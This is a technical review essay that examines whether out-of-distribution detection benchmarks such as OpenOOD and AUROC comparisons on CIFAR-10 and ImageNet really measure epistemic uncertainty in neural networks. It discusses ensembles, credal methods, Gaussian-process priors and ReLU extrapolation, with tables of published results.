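Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed standard tasks and measures for this problem. Their simple detector used the highest class probability of an ordinary trained network, which tends to be lower for foreign inputs than for inputs the network classifies correctly. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". According to the survey, earlier work on anomaly detection had often used poor or proprietary data. The new benchmarks were easy for anyone to run because they took their foreign inputs from existing data sets.

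Hendrycks and Gimpel wanted to detect errors and out-of-distribution inputs. At about the same time, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used out-of-distribution inputs to judge uncertainty estimates. They trained networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST and tested them on NotMNIST, which has images of letters in the same size. They had no true label probabilities for the letters, but they expected good predictions to be closer to uniform on the letters than on the digits.

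They reported their results as histograms of predictive entropy, which can range from 0 to 2.3 nats with ten classes. On the digits, both deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout had low entropy. On the letters, the ensemble's entropy rose quickly with the number of networks, while dropout's histogram kept a peak near zero, meaning that dropout classified some letters as digits with near certainty. The ensemble's networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a handwritten 1. A benchmark would count this agreement as a fault, although it is arguably reasonable given the resemblance.

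"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" reports two out-of-distribution tests on photos. In the first, networks trained on SVHN were tested on CIFAR-10, the reverse of the setup that later became common. In the second, networks trained on ImageNet's dog classes were tested on its other classes, and the uncertainty estimates for those unknown classes improved as the ensemble grew.

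Another test, closer to practical use, measured accuracy on a mix of the digits and the letters, counting only predictions above a chosen confidence. Every prediction for a letter is wrong, so a network that is sure about letters has low accuracy even among its confident predictions. This happened with dropout, and much less with ensembles. Unlike AUROC, this test and the histograms depend on the size of the probabilities. When papers switched to AUROC, they gained a single number for comparing methods but lost the information about size.

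Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) used the same histograms in a larger comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, with NotMNIST as the out-of-distribution set for MNIST and SVHN for CIFAR-10. They separated these tests from tests on distorted versions of the original images, such as blurred photos. They could check accuracy and calibration on the distorted images because a blurred photo of a cat keeps its correct label, but the house numbers in SVHN have no correct label among the CIFAR-10 classes.

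Most of their methods made confident predictions on the letters. Mean-field variational inference had higher entropy there, although it was the least accurate method on the digits. On SVHN, temperature scaling had the highest entropy. It divides a trained network's raw class scores by a constant chosen on validation data, and a constant above 1 makes every prediction less confident, including those on familiar images. High entropy on foreign images is therefore informative only when compared with the entropy on the network's own test set, as AUROC does.

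Later benchmarks standardised the choice of foreign data. *OpenOOD* (2022), a software platform that supported 35 methods at its release, has four benchmarks, each named after its in-distribution set: MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It divides the foreign sets into near-OOD sets, which differ from the training data only in what the images show, and far-OOD sets, which also differ obviously in style. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. For MNIST, NotMNIST counts as near because the backgrounds look alike.

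*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) tested nearly 40 methods on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and added a benchmark that uses 200 of them and takes less compute. It also closely evaluated Yang and colleagues' earlier "full-spectrum" setting, which tests detection together with generalisation to new styles. A detector should flag new classes but accept known classes in an unfamiliar style.

That requirement conflicts with some other uses of the test. In *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify ships and included corrupted ship photos among their OOD inputs. A method that flags these photos scores higher in their benchmark but would score lower in a full-spectrum one. *OpenOOD* says that the application determines what counts as a different distribution.

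### Why detection might be evidence about uncertainty

Detecting out-of-distribution inputs is useful in itself, but papers on uncertainty also use it as evidence that a method estimates epistemic uncertainty well. Wang and colleagues explain that researchers rely on such practical tasks because epistemic uncertainty has no ground truth.

Hofman and colleagues justify the OOD detection task by arguing that epistemic uncertainty should reflect a model's lack of knowledge, and that an input from a distribution absent from the training data is "the prototypical case of ignorance". A good estimate should therefore be systematically higher on OOD inputs than on in-distribution ones.

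This argument avoids the main difficulty with toy plots, which is that readers have to decide how wide the band should be. It assumes only that the network should be more uncertain about one group of inputs than another. Most people would accept that for house numbers shown to a network trained only on animals and vehicles. AUROC fits the argument well because it depends only on the order of the scores.

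The argument is also a reason to score inputs by epistemic rather than total uncertainty. Wang and colleagues point out that a good epistemic estimate should separate ambiguous in-distribution images from out-of-distribution ones. For example, two networks might both give even odds of cat and dog for a blurry photo, but confidently disagree about a house number. The two images can have the same total uncertainty, but the mutual information is higher for the house number.

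Researchers still commonly infer good epistemic uncertainty from good detection, though some reject this inference. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction Through Decalibration*, write that strong detection is a sign of a good representation of epistemic uncertainty. Their method starts from a single trained classifier and shifts its raw class scores up and down as far as it can without making the training data too improbable. This gives each class a range of plausible probabilities, and wide ranges mean high uncertainty. They plotted AUROC against training time on CIFAR-10 and reported that competing methods, which needed up to ten networks, scored only slightly higher.

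Out-of-distribution detection is also popular because it separates methods more clearly than some alternatives. Wang and colleagues computed six uncertainty scores from the same sets of predictions and tested each score on CIFAR-10 in two tasks, withholding doubtful predictions and detecting SVHN images. For withholding, the average area under the curve of accuracy against the share of withheld predictions ranged only from 0.976 to 0.982. For detection, the average AUROC ranged from 0.766 to 0.830. When a network is already right most of the time, withholding predictions can improve its accuracy only slightly. The wider spread in detection results makes it easier to pick a winner, but it isn't evidence that the winner estimates epistemic uncertainty better.

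### Twenty-three methods on ImageNet

Hofman and colleagues ran one of the broadest recent comparisons. They applied 23 methods to a ResNet50, a 50-layer image network already trained on ImageNet. Their near-OOD sets were SSB-hard and NINCO. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from classes that closely resemble those of ImageNet. NINCO has 5,879 images, which its creators inspected one by one to make sure none shows an ImageNet class. The far-OOD sets were iNaturalist, which has photos of plant and animal species, and Textures, which has pictures of surfaces.

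For each method, they used the measure of epistemic uncertainty from the paper that introduced the method. They ran everything three times and averaged the AUROC over the two data sets in each group. The table shows the single network and 12 of the 23 methods.

| Method | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Credal relative likelihood | 0.806 | 0.827 |
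| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Laplace | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.751 | 0.761 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| Deep deterministic uncertainty | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Efficient credal prediction | 0.644 | 0.678 |
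| Posterior network | 0.547 | 0.564 |

Seven methods beat the single network on both near and far sets. Five of them are in the table, from credal relative likelihood down to the deep ensemble. The other two, credal ensembling and credal Bayesian neural networks, had AUROCs of 0.800 on the near sets and about 0.82 on the far sets. Eleven methods did worse than the single network on both, including mean-field variational inference and both evidential models in the table (evidential deep learning and the posterior network). The remaining five had mixed results. Deep deterministic uncertainty, which scores an image by how unusual its internal features are, did much better than the single network on the far sets and much worse on the near ones. Dropout and the other three had AUROCs within about 0.004 of the single network's on both.

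A single network produces only one list of class probabilities, so its score has to come from that list and can't measure disagreement between predictions. Most of the 23 methods add something meant to represent epistemic uncertainty, but more than half of them did not clearly improve on this baseline, which has no such addition.

The better methods give real but modest gains. A deep ensemble ranks a random far-OOD image above a random ImageNet image 82% of the time, compared with 78% for the single network. The results varied by about 0.3 percentage points between runs. On the near-OOD sets, the ensemble's advantage is 0.6 percentage points.

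The ImageNet setup may put deep ensembles at a disadvantage. Their networks normally start from different random weights, but here all ten started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through randomness in further training. On CIFAR-10, where Hofman and colleagues trained every network from scratch, the ensemble's AUROC on near-OOD images was 0.029 higher (0.901 against 0.872). The two experiments also used different networks and images, so the shared starting weights may not fully explain the difference in results.

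The credal methods make better use of several networks by summarising their predictions differently. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that are all considered plausible. The credal wrapper builds one from the lowest and highest probabilities that the networks give each class. Its uncertainty score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set. If two networks give "yes" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, this difference is 0.35 nats, while the mutual information is 0.06. The wrapper used the same ten trained networks as the deep ensemble, so its higher AUROC comes from the way it scores uncertainty.

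The temperature scaling result is the hardest to reconcile with the argument. The method adjusts a single network and adds no representation of epistemic uncertainty, yet it beat the deep ensemble on the near sets. It can change AUROC because it divides the raw class scores, which can change which of two images has the higher entropy. Dividing all the uncertainty scores by a constant would leave AUROC unchanged. For example, an image with class probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and one with 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has 0.64. At a temperature of 2, the first stays at 0.69 while the second rises to 0.97, so the order reverses. Such changes can improve detection without measuring what the network has yet to learn.

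The average over two data sets also hides large differences. The deep ensemble had an AUROC of 0.717 on SSB-hard and 0.849 on NINCO, although both count as near-OOD. Far-OOD sets are not always easier than near ones, since the ensemble had a lower AUROC on both far sets, Textures (0.825) and iNaturalist (0.815), than on NINCO.

The original paper on efficient credal prediction, which shares several authors with *probly*, described the method's OOD detection on CIFAR-10 as competitive. In the *probly* benchmark, however, the method did far worse, with an AUROC of 0.616 for near-OOD images and 0.600 for far-OOD images, compared with 0.872 and 0.912 for a single network. The *probly* experiments set the method's main parameter, which controls how improbable the training data may become, to 0.5, and the original tests may have used another value.

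### Tests for regression

OOD tests are much less common for regression, partly because it is harder to find OOD data that the network can take as input. A network trained on photos of animals can take photos of house numbers once they are resized. But a network that predicts the strength of concrete from eight measurements can't take a row from a data set about wine, which has different columns.

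Pequignot, Yeganehparast and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Variational Inference*, made up out-of-distribution inputs by drawing each column's value independently and uniformly between that column's lowest and highest values. The resulting combinations are often unlike anything in the training data. For example, an input in the concrete dataset might combine the most cement with the most water, even if no real mix in the data did.

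Pequignot and colleagues then compared histograms of epistemic uncertainty for training inputs, test inputs and artificial inputs. Monte Carlo dropout and mean-field variational inference gave all three groups similar uncertainty. Deep ensembles and HMC partly separated the artificial inputs from the others, and FuNN-HyVI, one of the paper's own methods, separated them most clearly. Its error and likelihood scores on ordinary test data were often close to those of a closely related method that separated the groups less well. They concluded that such scores are a doubtful guide to uncertainty on OOD inputs.

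FuNN-HyVI's success is weaker evidence than it looks, because its training used inputs from the same artificial distribution as the test. The method approximates a posterior over functions, and its loss favors functions that differ from one another on those inputs. The test therefore measured something close to what FuNN-HyVI was trained to do, whereas dropout, ensembles and HMC did not use those inputs in training.

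Pequignot and colleagues also suggest that FuNN-HyVI might give better uncertainty than HMC, since it was less certain about the artificial inputs. A larger difference in uncertainty between ordinary and unusual inputs is an advantage if the aim is to flag the unusual ones. But HMC is the standard for approximating the posterior for a given network and prior, so a method that is much less certain than an accurate HMC run approximates that posterior poorly, even if it detects unusual inputs well.

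## Whether out-of-distribution detection measures epistemic uncertainty

If a method detects out-of-distribution inputs better than an accurate HMC run does, either the method has improved on the posterior or the benchmark measures something other than epistemic uncertainty. Several papers argue for the second explanation. The simplest argument is that a classifier's uncertainty is about which of its known labels fits an input, whereas out-of-distribution detection means deciding whether the input came from the training distribution.

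### Which label, or which source?

Suppose someone has to sort photos into three boxes labelled airplane, cat and truck. They would probably put a photo of a dog in the cat box without much hesitation, because a dog looks far more like a cat than like a truck. They would notice that it isn't a cat, but they would have no way to record that. An ordinary classifier with these three classes has the same limitation, because its probabilities for them always add up to one, which leaves no probability for "none of these".

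Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, built this case by training an 18-layer image network to 95% accuracy on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, then showing it dogs. The dogs' features, the numbers the network computes just before its class scores, overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. One common detector uses the Mahalanobis distance from an input's features to the nearest class centre, which adjusts for how much the features normally vary in each direction. Its AUROC for the dogs was 0.537, barely better than chance. Scores computed from the class probabilities have the same problem, since the probabilities depend only on the features.

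The network was trained correctly. Fur is enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, so training did not require it to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs. An ensemble would help only if its networks had learned different features, because networks that all rely on fur will all predict "cat".

Li and colleagues describe two ways label uncertainty can cause errors in out-of-distribution detection. One is that familiar inputs can have high label uncertainty. Many ImageNet photos show several objects, so more than one label is right. The researchers used human annotations to find these photos and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000. The uncertainty scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

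That result counts against total uncertainty more than against epistemic uncertainty, because the scores in this test, such as entropy and the highest class probability, mix epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. A photo with two right answers has high aleatoric uncertainty, which mutual information is meant to exclude. A defender of the benchmark can therefore accept the figure of 0.6 and insist that the benchmark be used with an epistemic score.

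Foreign inputs with low label uncertainty are harder to explain away. On the striped patterns in the Textures set, every detection score based on class scores did about as badly as chance. Li and colleagues also tested 14 image models with ImageNet as the in-distribution set and three foreign sets. When the threshold on the highest class probability was set to accept 95% of the ImageNet photos, it also accepted 66.5% of the foreign images on average. Larger models did better, with the share on ImageNet-OOD falling from 83% for an 18-layer network to 56% for a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data. All these scores come from single networks, so they don't show how many of the same images an ensemble would have caught.

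To estimate how well any detector could do, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of ImageNet and out-of-distribution images, with labels marking which were which. Real detectors don't get these labels. Even with features from the largest model, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 0.05 below a perfect score. They call this gap irreducible, although a nonlinear classifier might close some of it. Real detectors did worse, partly because they have no information about which features matter. Keeping only the feature directions that best separated ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet improved the Mahalanobis detector on ImageNet-OOD but made it worse on textures and on photos of species.

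Confidence on out-of-distribution inputs isn't always a fault. Li and colleagues tested a version of the language model BART trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their out-of-distribution data was SNLI, a set of sentence pairs based on image captions. At the usual threshold, at least 95% of these pairs passed as in-distribution. The benchmark counts this as a failure to detect, but SNLI uses the same three labels, so a model that has learned the task can be both confident and right about captions.

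### What an exact posterior does away from the data

Papers that introduce approximate Bayesian methods often report out-of-distribution detection results, which suggests that the exact posterior would detect such inputs well. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) examines whether it would. The paper starts with a thought experiment that also appears in a workshop paper, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021). In it, a learner considers only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input. The data come from g and cover a limited range. Once the data rule out h, the learner knows the function everywhere, including where there are no data.

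Suppose the true function is g(x) = x, the only alternative is h(x) = x + 1, and the noise has standard deviation 1. Each observation favours g by half a nat on average, so after 20 observations the odds are typically around e¹⁰, or 22,000 to 1. The epistemic standard deviation is then about 0.007. Even if all 20 inputs lay between 0 and 1, it is the same at x = 0.5 and x = 1,000. This score therefore has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, yet the uncertainty is correct for someone who knows that one of the two functions is true.

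Neural networks can represent far more than two functions, so the functions in their posteriors might still disagree away from the data. D'Angelo and Henning tested this on regression problems, where the posterior of an infinitely wide network is a GP that we can compute exactly. They placed 20 training points in two clusters in a plane. With the RBF covariance function, exp(−d²/2ℓ²), uncertainty was low around the clusters and high everywhere else. With the covariance function of a wide network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), uncertainty didn't follow the data in this way. HMC samples from networks of ordinary width gave similar pictures, so the infinite width doesn't explain the result.

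They repeated this with 50 points on two concentric rings. The centre and the space between the rings contain no data, so a good detector should be uncertain in both. The RBF kernel and a network built from units that respond only near a particular point were uncertain in both regions, but ReLU networks were not. This is compatible with Foong and colleagues' finding that an exact ReLU posterior can be more uncertain between two clusters than at them, because higher uncertainty in one gap doesn't mean that uncertainty is higher everywhere data is missing.

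The reason lies in the formula for the posterior variance of a GP:

variance at x = k(x, x) − Σ βᵢ(x) · k(x, xᵢ)

Here k is the covariance function, the xᵢ are the training inputs and the weights βᵢ depend on where those inputs lie. With the RBF kernel, the prior variance k(x, x) is the same everywhere and k(x, xᵢ) shrinks quickly with distance, so a training point can lower the variance only nearby. D'Angelo and Henning loosely describe the resulting variance as a constant minus the density of the training inputs, which is close to what out-of-distribution detection requires.

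For a ReLU network, the prior variance grows with distance from the origin. With two inputs, one hidden layer and variances of 1 for the weights and biases, their formula gives 1.5 + |x|²/4, which is 1.5 at the origin, 3.5 at the centre of either cluster and 51.5 at (10, 10). Before training, the network's uncertainty is therefore lowest at the origin, which happens to lie midway between the two clusters.

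The RBF kernel's advantage as a prior for detection did not carry over to images. D'Angelo and Henning split the MNIST digits into five tasks, each with two digits to tell apart and 1,000 training images. They treated the labels as the numbers −1 and 1, which kept the posteriors exact. The out-of-distribution images showed either the other eight digits or clothing.

| Prior | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
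|---|---|---|---|
| RBF kernel, ℓ = 1 | 99.4% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF kernel, ℓ = 5 | 99.5% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF kernel, ℓ = 10 | 99.4% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| Wide ReLU network, one hidden layer | 98.9% | 0.884 | 0.995 |

The ReLU prior is best at detecting clothing images as out-of-distribution. D'Angelo and Henning explain that distance in pixel values is a poor guide to what an image shows, and that some out-of-distribution images are closer to the training images than some of the test digits are. No length scale can give those out-of-distribution images higher uncertainty than those digits.

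Every posterior in the table is exact, yet the AUROC on clothing ranges from 0.893 to 0.995. An accurate approximation of the posterior for ℓ = 1 should therefore score about 0.893. A crude approximation that reached 0.95 would score higher on the benchmark because of its approximation error. D'Angelo and Henning conclude that we can't judge an approximation by its detection performance unless we know how well the exact posterior detects out-of-distribution inputs.

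I think this is the strongest argument against the usual practice, because it doesn't depend on what we count as foreign or on any other definition. It still leaves one use for the benchmark, which is comparing priors. If the inference is exact and only the prior varies, as in the table, the AUROC shows which prior leads to more doubt about clothing than about digits.

A better prior can also lower the out-of-distribution detection score. D'Angelo and Henning fitted 35 noisy points from a sine wave with an RBF kernel and with a periodic kernel, which assumes that the curve repeats. The periodic kernel cut the mean squared error on held-out points from 0.029 to 0.014. But its uncertainty no longer rose outside the range of the data, as expected under that assumption.

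### Whether more data would remove the uncertainty

Li and colleagues go further and argue that epistemic uncertainty is the wrong quantity for out-of-distribution detection even in principle. They write that with unlimited in-distribution data, the posterior over the weights collapses and the model becomes extremely confident in its parameters. Epistemic uncertainty would then be low for every input, including out-of-distribution inputs, so it could not be used to detect them.

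They illustrate this by training only a linear layer, on features from an 18-layer network trained on ImageNet, to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. They put a prior on the layer's weights and approximated the posterior with a Gaussian. As they added training data, the posterior narrowed and out-of-distribution detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single trained layer with no uncertainty about its weights.

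In a linear model, epistemic uncertainty almost always shrinks far from the training data as observations accumulate. For example, if y = wx plus noise of variance 1, the prior variance of w is 1, and all n training inputs are at 1 or −1, then the posterior variance of w is 1/(1 + n). The epistemic variance of the prediction at x = 10 is therefore 100/(1 + n), which falls from 10 after 9 observations to 0.01 after 9,999, even though none of them is near x = 10. The exception is a feature that never varies in training. If a second feature is always zero, its weight keeps its prior variance however much data there is, and predictions stay uncertain wherever that feature is not zero.

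A GP with an RBF kernel behaves very differently. Let the prior variance be 1 and the noise variance 0.01, and suppose there are a million training points, all at least five length scales away from x. The data can reduce the variance at x by at most the sum of the squared covariances divided by the noise variance:

10⁶ · e⁻²⁵ / 0.01 ≈ 0.0014

More than 99.8% of the prior variance remains. No realistic amount of data at that distance makes the model confident about x.

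With unlimited observations spread over an interval, the variance at x would eventually fall to zero under an RBF prior, because curves drawn from that prior are so smooth that knowing one exactly on any interval, however short, determines it everywhere. With a rougher prior, the variance never reaches zero. For example, if the covariance is exp(−d/ℓ), knowing the entire curve up to some edge still leaves a variance of 1 − exp(−2d/ℓ) at distance d past the edge, which is 0.86 at one length scale and 0.998 at three.

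D'Angelo and Henning also point out that a model's uncertainty outside the range of the training inputs may not vanish with infinite data. They question whether we should still call it epistemic, since more data of the same kind would not reduce it, as in Young's example with the hidden bit.

Li and colleagues' inference that uncertainty vanishes with unlimited data therefore holds when the data determine the function everywhere, as they do with two candidate functions or with a linear layer whose features vary in every direction. It fails for priors that leave the function undetermined far from the data. But their conclusion that epistemic uncertainty and foreignness are different things doesn't require the inference to hold in general, since a single correct posterior that has no epistemic uncertainty about a foreign input is enough to establish it. Such an example doesn't show that more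 data generally makes detection worse.

In Li and colleagues' survey of 54 pretrained models, those with higher accuracy on ImageNet were generally better at detecting out-of-distribution images from the highest class probability they assigned. The models differed in design as well as in training data, but varied data probably help by teaching features that a narrow task would not require.

The survey also found an exception among models that had already seen the classes of ImageNet-OOD during pretraining, before their final training on ImageNet's thousand classes. Their AUROC rose sharply, with almost no change in accuracy. These models made less confident predictions for images of classes they had already been trained on, so their higher AUROC can hardly reflect greater epistemic uncertainty about those classes.

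### ReLU classifiers far from the data

Turning class scores into probabilities creates a further problem for classifiers. In any direction away from the data, a ReLU network's class scores eventually change linearly with distance, as its predictions do in regression. Suppose two networks tell cats from dogs, and at distance t in some direction their log-odds for "cat" are 0.5t and t. At t = 2, they give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.88. At t = 20, the log-odds are 10 and 20, and both probabilities exceed 0.9999.

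The log-odds differ by 1 at the nearer point and by 10 at the farther one. If the networks were doing regression, the error band would be ten times as wide at the farther point. As classifiers, they predict almost the same probabilities there, and the mutual information falls from 0.018 nats to almost zero. If the two lines sloped in opposite directions, each network would assign nearly all the probability to a different class, and the mutual information would approach 0.69 nats. In both cases, the mutual information approaches a constant as the distance grows.

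In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved that common uncertainty techniques for ReLU classifiers extend a fixed level of confidence into regions without data, and concluded that these techniques can't reliably detect out-of-distribution inputs. They attributed this to the combination of piecewise linear networks, a saturating softmax and the usual uncertainty scores.

Better inference doesn't necessarily solve the problem. D'Angelo and Henning turned their two clusters into a classification task and sampled a small ReLU network with HMC. The samples disagreed little even in parts of the plane without training points. The same effect limits what we can learn about classifiers from toy regression plots, because a band that widens past the end of the data may consist of diverging lines that would all give the same class.

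It is less clear how much this result matters in practice for images. It concerns inputs arbitrarily far from the data, but pixel values have a fixed range, and a photo of a house number stays within it. The result applies more directly to measurements without an upper limit, such as a blood value recorded in the wrong unit.

### Good detectors that are poor at spotting errors

Conversely, a method can detect out-of-distribution inputs without measuring anything about the classifier's predictions. For example, a detector that checks only whether an image's colours are typical of the training set would have the same AUROC whether it was attached to an excellent classifier or to one that guesses at random. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, call detection "model-agnostic" for this reason.

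They studied methods that use a single network to estimate epistemic uncertainty, mostly from where an input's features lie in feature space. One, DCU, first trains the network to recognise altered copies of the same image, which encourages it to keep more information about each image than the classes require. It then fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and treats improbable features as a sign of uncertainty. Another, SNGP, replaces the network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process.

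Postels and colleagues trained each method on CIFAR-10 and tested how well it detected images from other data sets, as is usual. They also tested it on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and other corruptions, measuring how often a wrong prediction had higher uncertainty than a right one. All three columns of results are AUROCs.

| Method | Detecting SVHN | Detecting CIFAR-100 | Separating wrong from right predictions |
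|---|---|---|---|
| DCU | 0.992 | 0.921 | 0.794 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.937 | 0.758 | 0.850 |
| SNGP | 0.925 | 0.861 | 0.833 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.885 | 0.820 | 0.866 |
| Deep deterministic uncertainty | 0.663 | 0.638 | 0.673 |

DCU detects SVHN house numbers as out-of-distribution almost perfectly and is far ahead of the other methods on CIFAR-100. But it is barely better at separating wrong predictions from right ones than the entropy of an ordinary network, which scored 0.782. Dropout was the best of the five methods at spotting errors but only fourth at detecting SVHN.

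In a test where networks labelled every pixel of simulated driving scenes with changing light and rain, deep deterministic uncertainty detected wrongly labelled pixels with an AUROC of 0.467, slightly worse than random. The entropy of an ordinary network scored 0.854. This shows that a score based on features can be a poor guide to whether predictions are correct. However, the method did badly on both tests here, so it is not an example of a good out-of-distribution detector that fails at other tasks.

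The comparison between detecting data sets and spotting errors is limited because DCU's network was more accurate to begin with (94.5% on clean images, against 88.5% for dropout), so the two methods had different errors to find. Heavy blur can also make an image ambiguous, and an epistemic score isn't supposed to respond to that. A low figure in the last column therefore doesn't prove that a method's epistemic estimates are poor, but it does show that success at detection doesn't tell a user which predictions to trust.

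DCU did not score highest on every foreign set either. On STL10, another collection of small photos, its AUROC was 0.725, against 0.875 for the ensemble. STL10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, and Li and colleagues used the photos from those nine classes to test whether a CIFAR-10 network still classifies correctly on pictures from a new source. The AUROC comparison therefore rewards a network for being uncertain about photos that it should classify correctly in Li and colleagues' test.

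These two aims can conflict in training. Li and colleagues trained one network normally and another with outlier exposure, which adds foreign images during training and teaches the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes for those images. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the foreign sets with new classes, but it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images that showed the original classes in a different style or with corruptions. The network had learned to make uncertain predictions on images that it could otherwise have classified.

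A detector that models the training inputs perfectly can do worse than one that models them badly. Li and colleagues show this with inputs that are single numbers. Familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, foreign ones follow a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1, and the detector flags whatever is improbable under its own Gaussian model. With the correct mean of 0, it flags numbers far from zero in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. As the model's mean moves towards minus infinity, the detector flags larger numbers instead, and the AUROC rises to 0.92. The wrong model does better because the foreign inputs in this example happen to be larger on average than the familiar ones.

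### The case for keeping the test

Some systems need to flag out-of-distribution inputs. A network that grades photos of the retina shouldn't return a diagnosis for a photo of a knee, and it doesn't matter to the hospital whether the warning comes from a posterior or from a separate program that checks colours. AUROC is a suitable measure for this purpose if the out-of-distribution test set resembles the unfamiliar inputs the system will receive. The objections are to inferring from good detection that a method also estimates epistemic uncertainty well.

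Recent papers mostly keep the benchmark but no longer rely on it alone. In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens (2026) use it as one of three tests of a method that splits epistemic uncertainty into a share for each class. Each class's share is the variance of its predicted probability divided by twice the mean, and the shares add up to approximately the mutual information. In the second test, they withhold doubtful gradings of diabetic eye disease, and in the third, they check whether the epistemic score changes when they add wrong labels to the training data. They report that across all three tests the quality of the posterior approximation mattered at least as much as the choice of score, and a detection result alone can't separate these two influences.

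Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues give the most explicit defence in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (October 2026). They report detection results, cite Li and colleagues' objection and write that they don't claim to resolve it, but they argue that it applies less to their own method, which compares each input directly with the training data.

The method counts the training examples of each class around an input in feature space, giving closer examples more weight. Dividing each class's count by the total, e, gives a best estimate of the label probabilities. The credal set contains every distribution whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from this estimate is at most log(1/α)/e, where the user chooses the plausibility level α. For two classes with equal counts and α = 0.95, the probability of either class ranges from 0.45 to 0.55 if the total count is 10, and from 0.10 to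 0.90 if it is 0.1.

On CIFAR-10, this method had an AUROC of 0.931 for CIFAR-100 and 0.980 for SVHN, compared with at most 0.918 and 0.972 for six other credal methods. Sparse evidence near an input is a good reason to be uncertain about its label. But the method can't help with the dogs in Li and colleagues' experiment. The dogs' features matched those of cats, so the count around a dog would be high and the credal set narrow. The method is also built to widen its sets for unusual features, so its success at finding images that have them is not very surprising.

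Löhr and colleagues also compare uncertainty with the classifier's performance. On increasingly corrupted images of blood cells, the credal sets from their method grew as accuracy fell, while those from the other methods hardly changed. They also check how often the sets contain the true label distribution, which requires data where that distribution is known.

D'Angelo and Henning suggest searching for inputs where the model is certain and checking that they look like training data, instead of choosing a foreign data set and checking that uncertainty is high there. This avoids having to guess which foreign inputs matter. They searched a few flat slices through the space of digit images, and the points where a wide ReLU network was least uncertain barely looked like digits. A standard benchmark would have missed this because it never includes such images, and the same network prior had an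 AUROC of 0.995 when the foreign data were images of clothing.

They also describe how the ordinary benchmark could compare approximations fairly. Researchers would need to find problems on which the exact posterior is known to detect out-of-distribution inputs especially well, then run the approximate methods on those problems with the same network and prior. A low AUROC would then be evidence of a poor approximation, but an AUROC matching the exact posterior's would be weaker evidence of a good one, because AUROC doesn't depend on the size of the uncertainties.

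## How data sets, scores and tuning change the ranking of methods

Published rankings disagree about which method best flags foreign images, even setting aside whether the scores measure epistemic uncertainty. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-100 as the foreign set, Postels and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.820 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.758 for a deep ensemble. Hofman and colleagues' 2025 study of uncertainty measures found the opposite order on the same data sets, with 0.829 for dropout and 0.860 for the ensemble. The two groups trained their own networks with their own settings, so we can't tell from these figures alone what caused the reversal. Experiments that vary one choice at a time are more informative about the cause.

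### One pair of methods, nine comparisons

In their 2025 study, Hofman and colleagues trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and compared an ensemble of five networks, dropout before the last layer, and a Laplace approximation, which here puts a Gaussian around the trained weights of the last layer. They computed three epistemic scores from each method's predictions: mutual information, the average squared difference between the individual predictions and their mean, and the zero-one score, which is above zero only when the predictions disagree about the most likely class. The out-of-distribution sets were CIFAR-100, SVHN and Places365, a collection of scene photos.

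The table gives the AUROC of the ensemble, then that of Laplace.

| Foreign set | Mutual information | Squared difference | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.860 / 0.845 | 0.852 / 0.836 | 0.762 / 0.808 |
| Places365 | 0.856 / 0.863 | 0.846 / 0.850 | 0.758 / 0.825 |
| SVHN | 0.872 / 0.865 | 0.868 / 0.856 | 0.776 / 0.826 |

The ensemble wins four of the nine comparisons and Laplace wins five. A correctly run evaluation that used only CIFAR-100 and mutual information would favor the ensemble, and one that used only Places365 would favor Laplace.

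Some of these gaps could be due to chance. On SVHN, the two methods' mutual information results differ by only 0.007, and each has a standard deviation of 0.005 over three runs. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the reversal on CIFAR-100, where the ensemble leads by 0.015 with one score and trails by 0.046 with another, and no standard deviation exceeds 0.002. Dropout's place in the ranking was stable, as it came last in all nine comparisons.

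### Foreign sets with familiar objects in them

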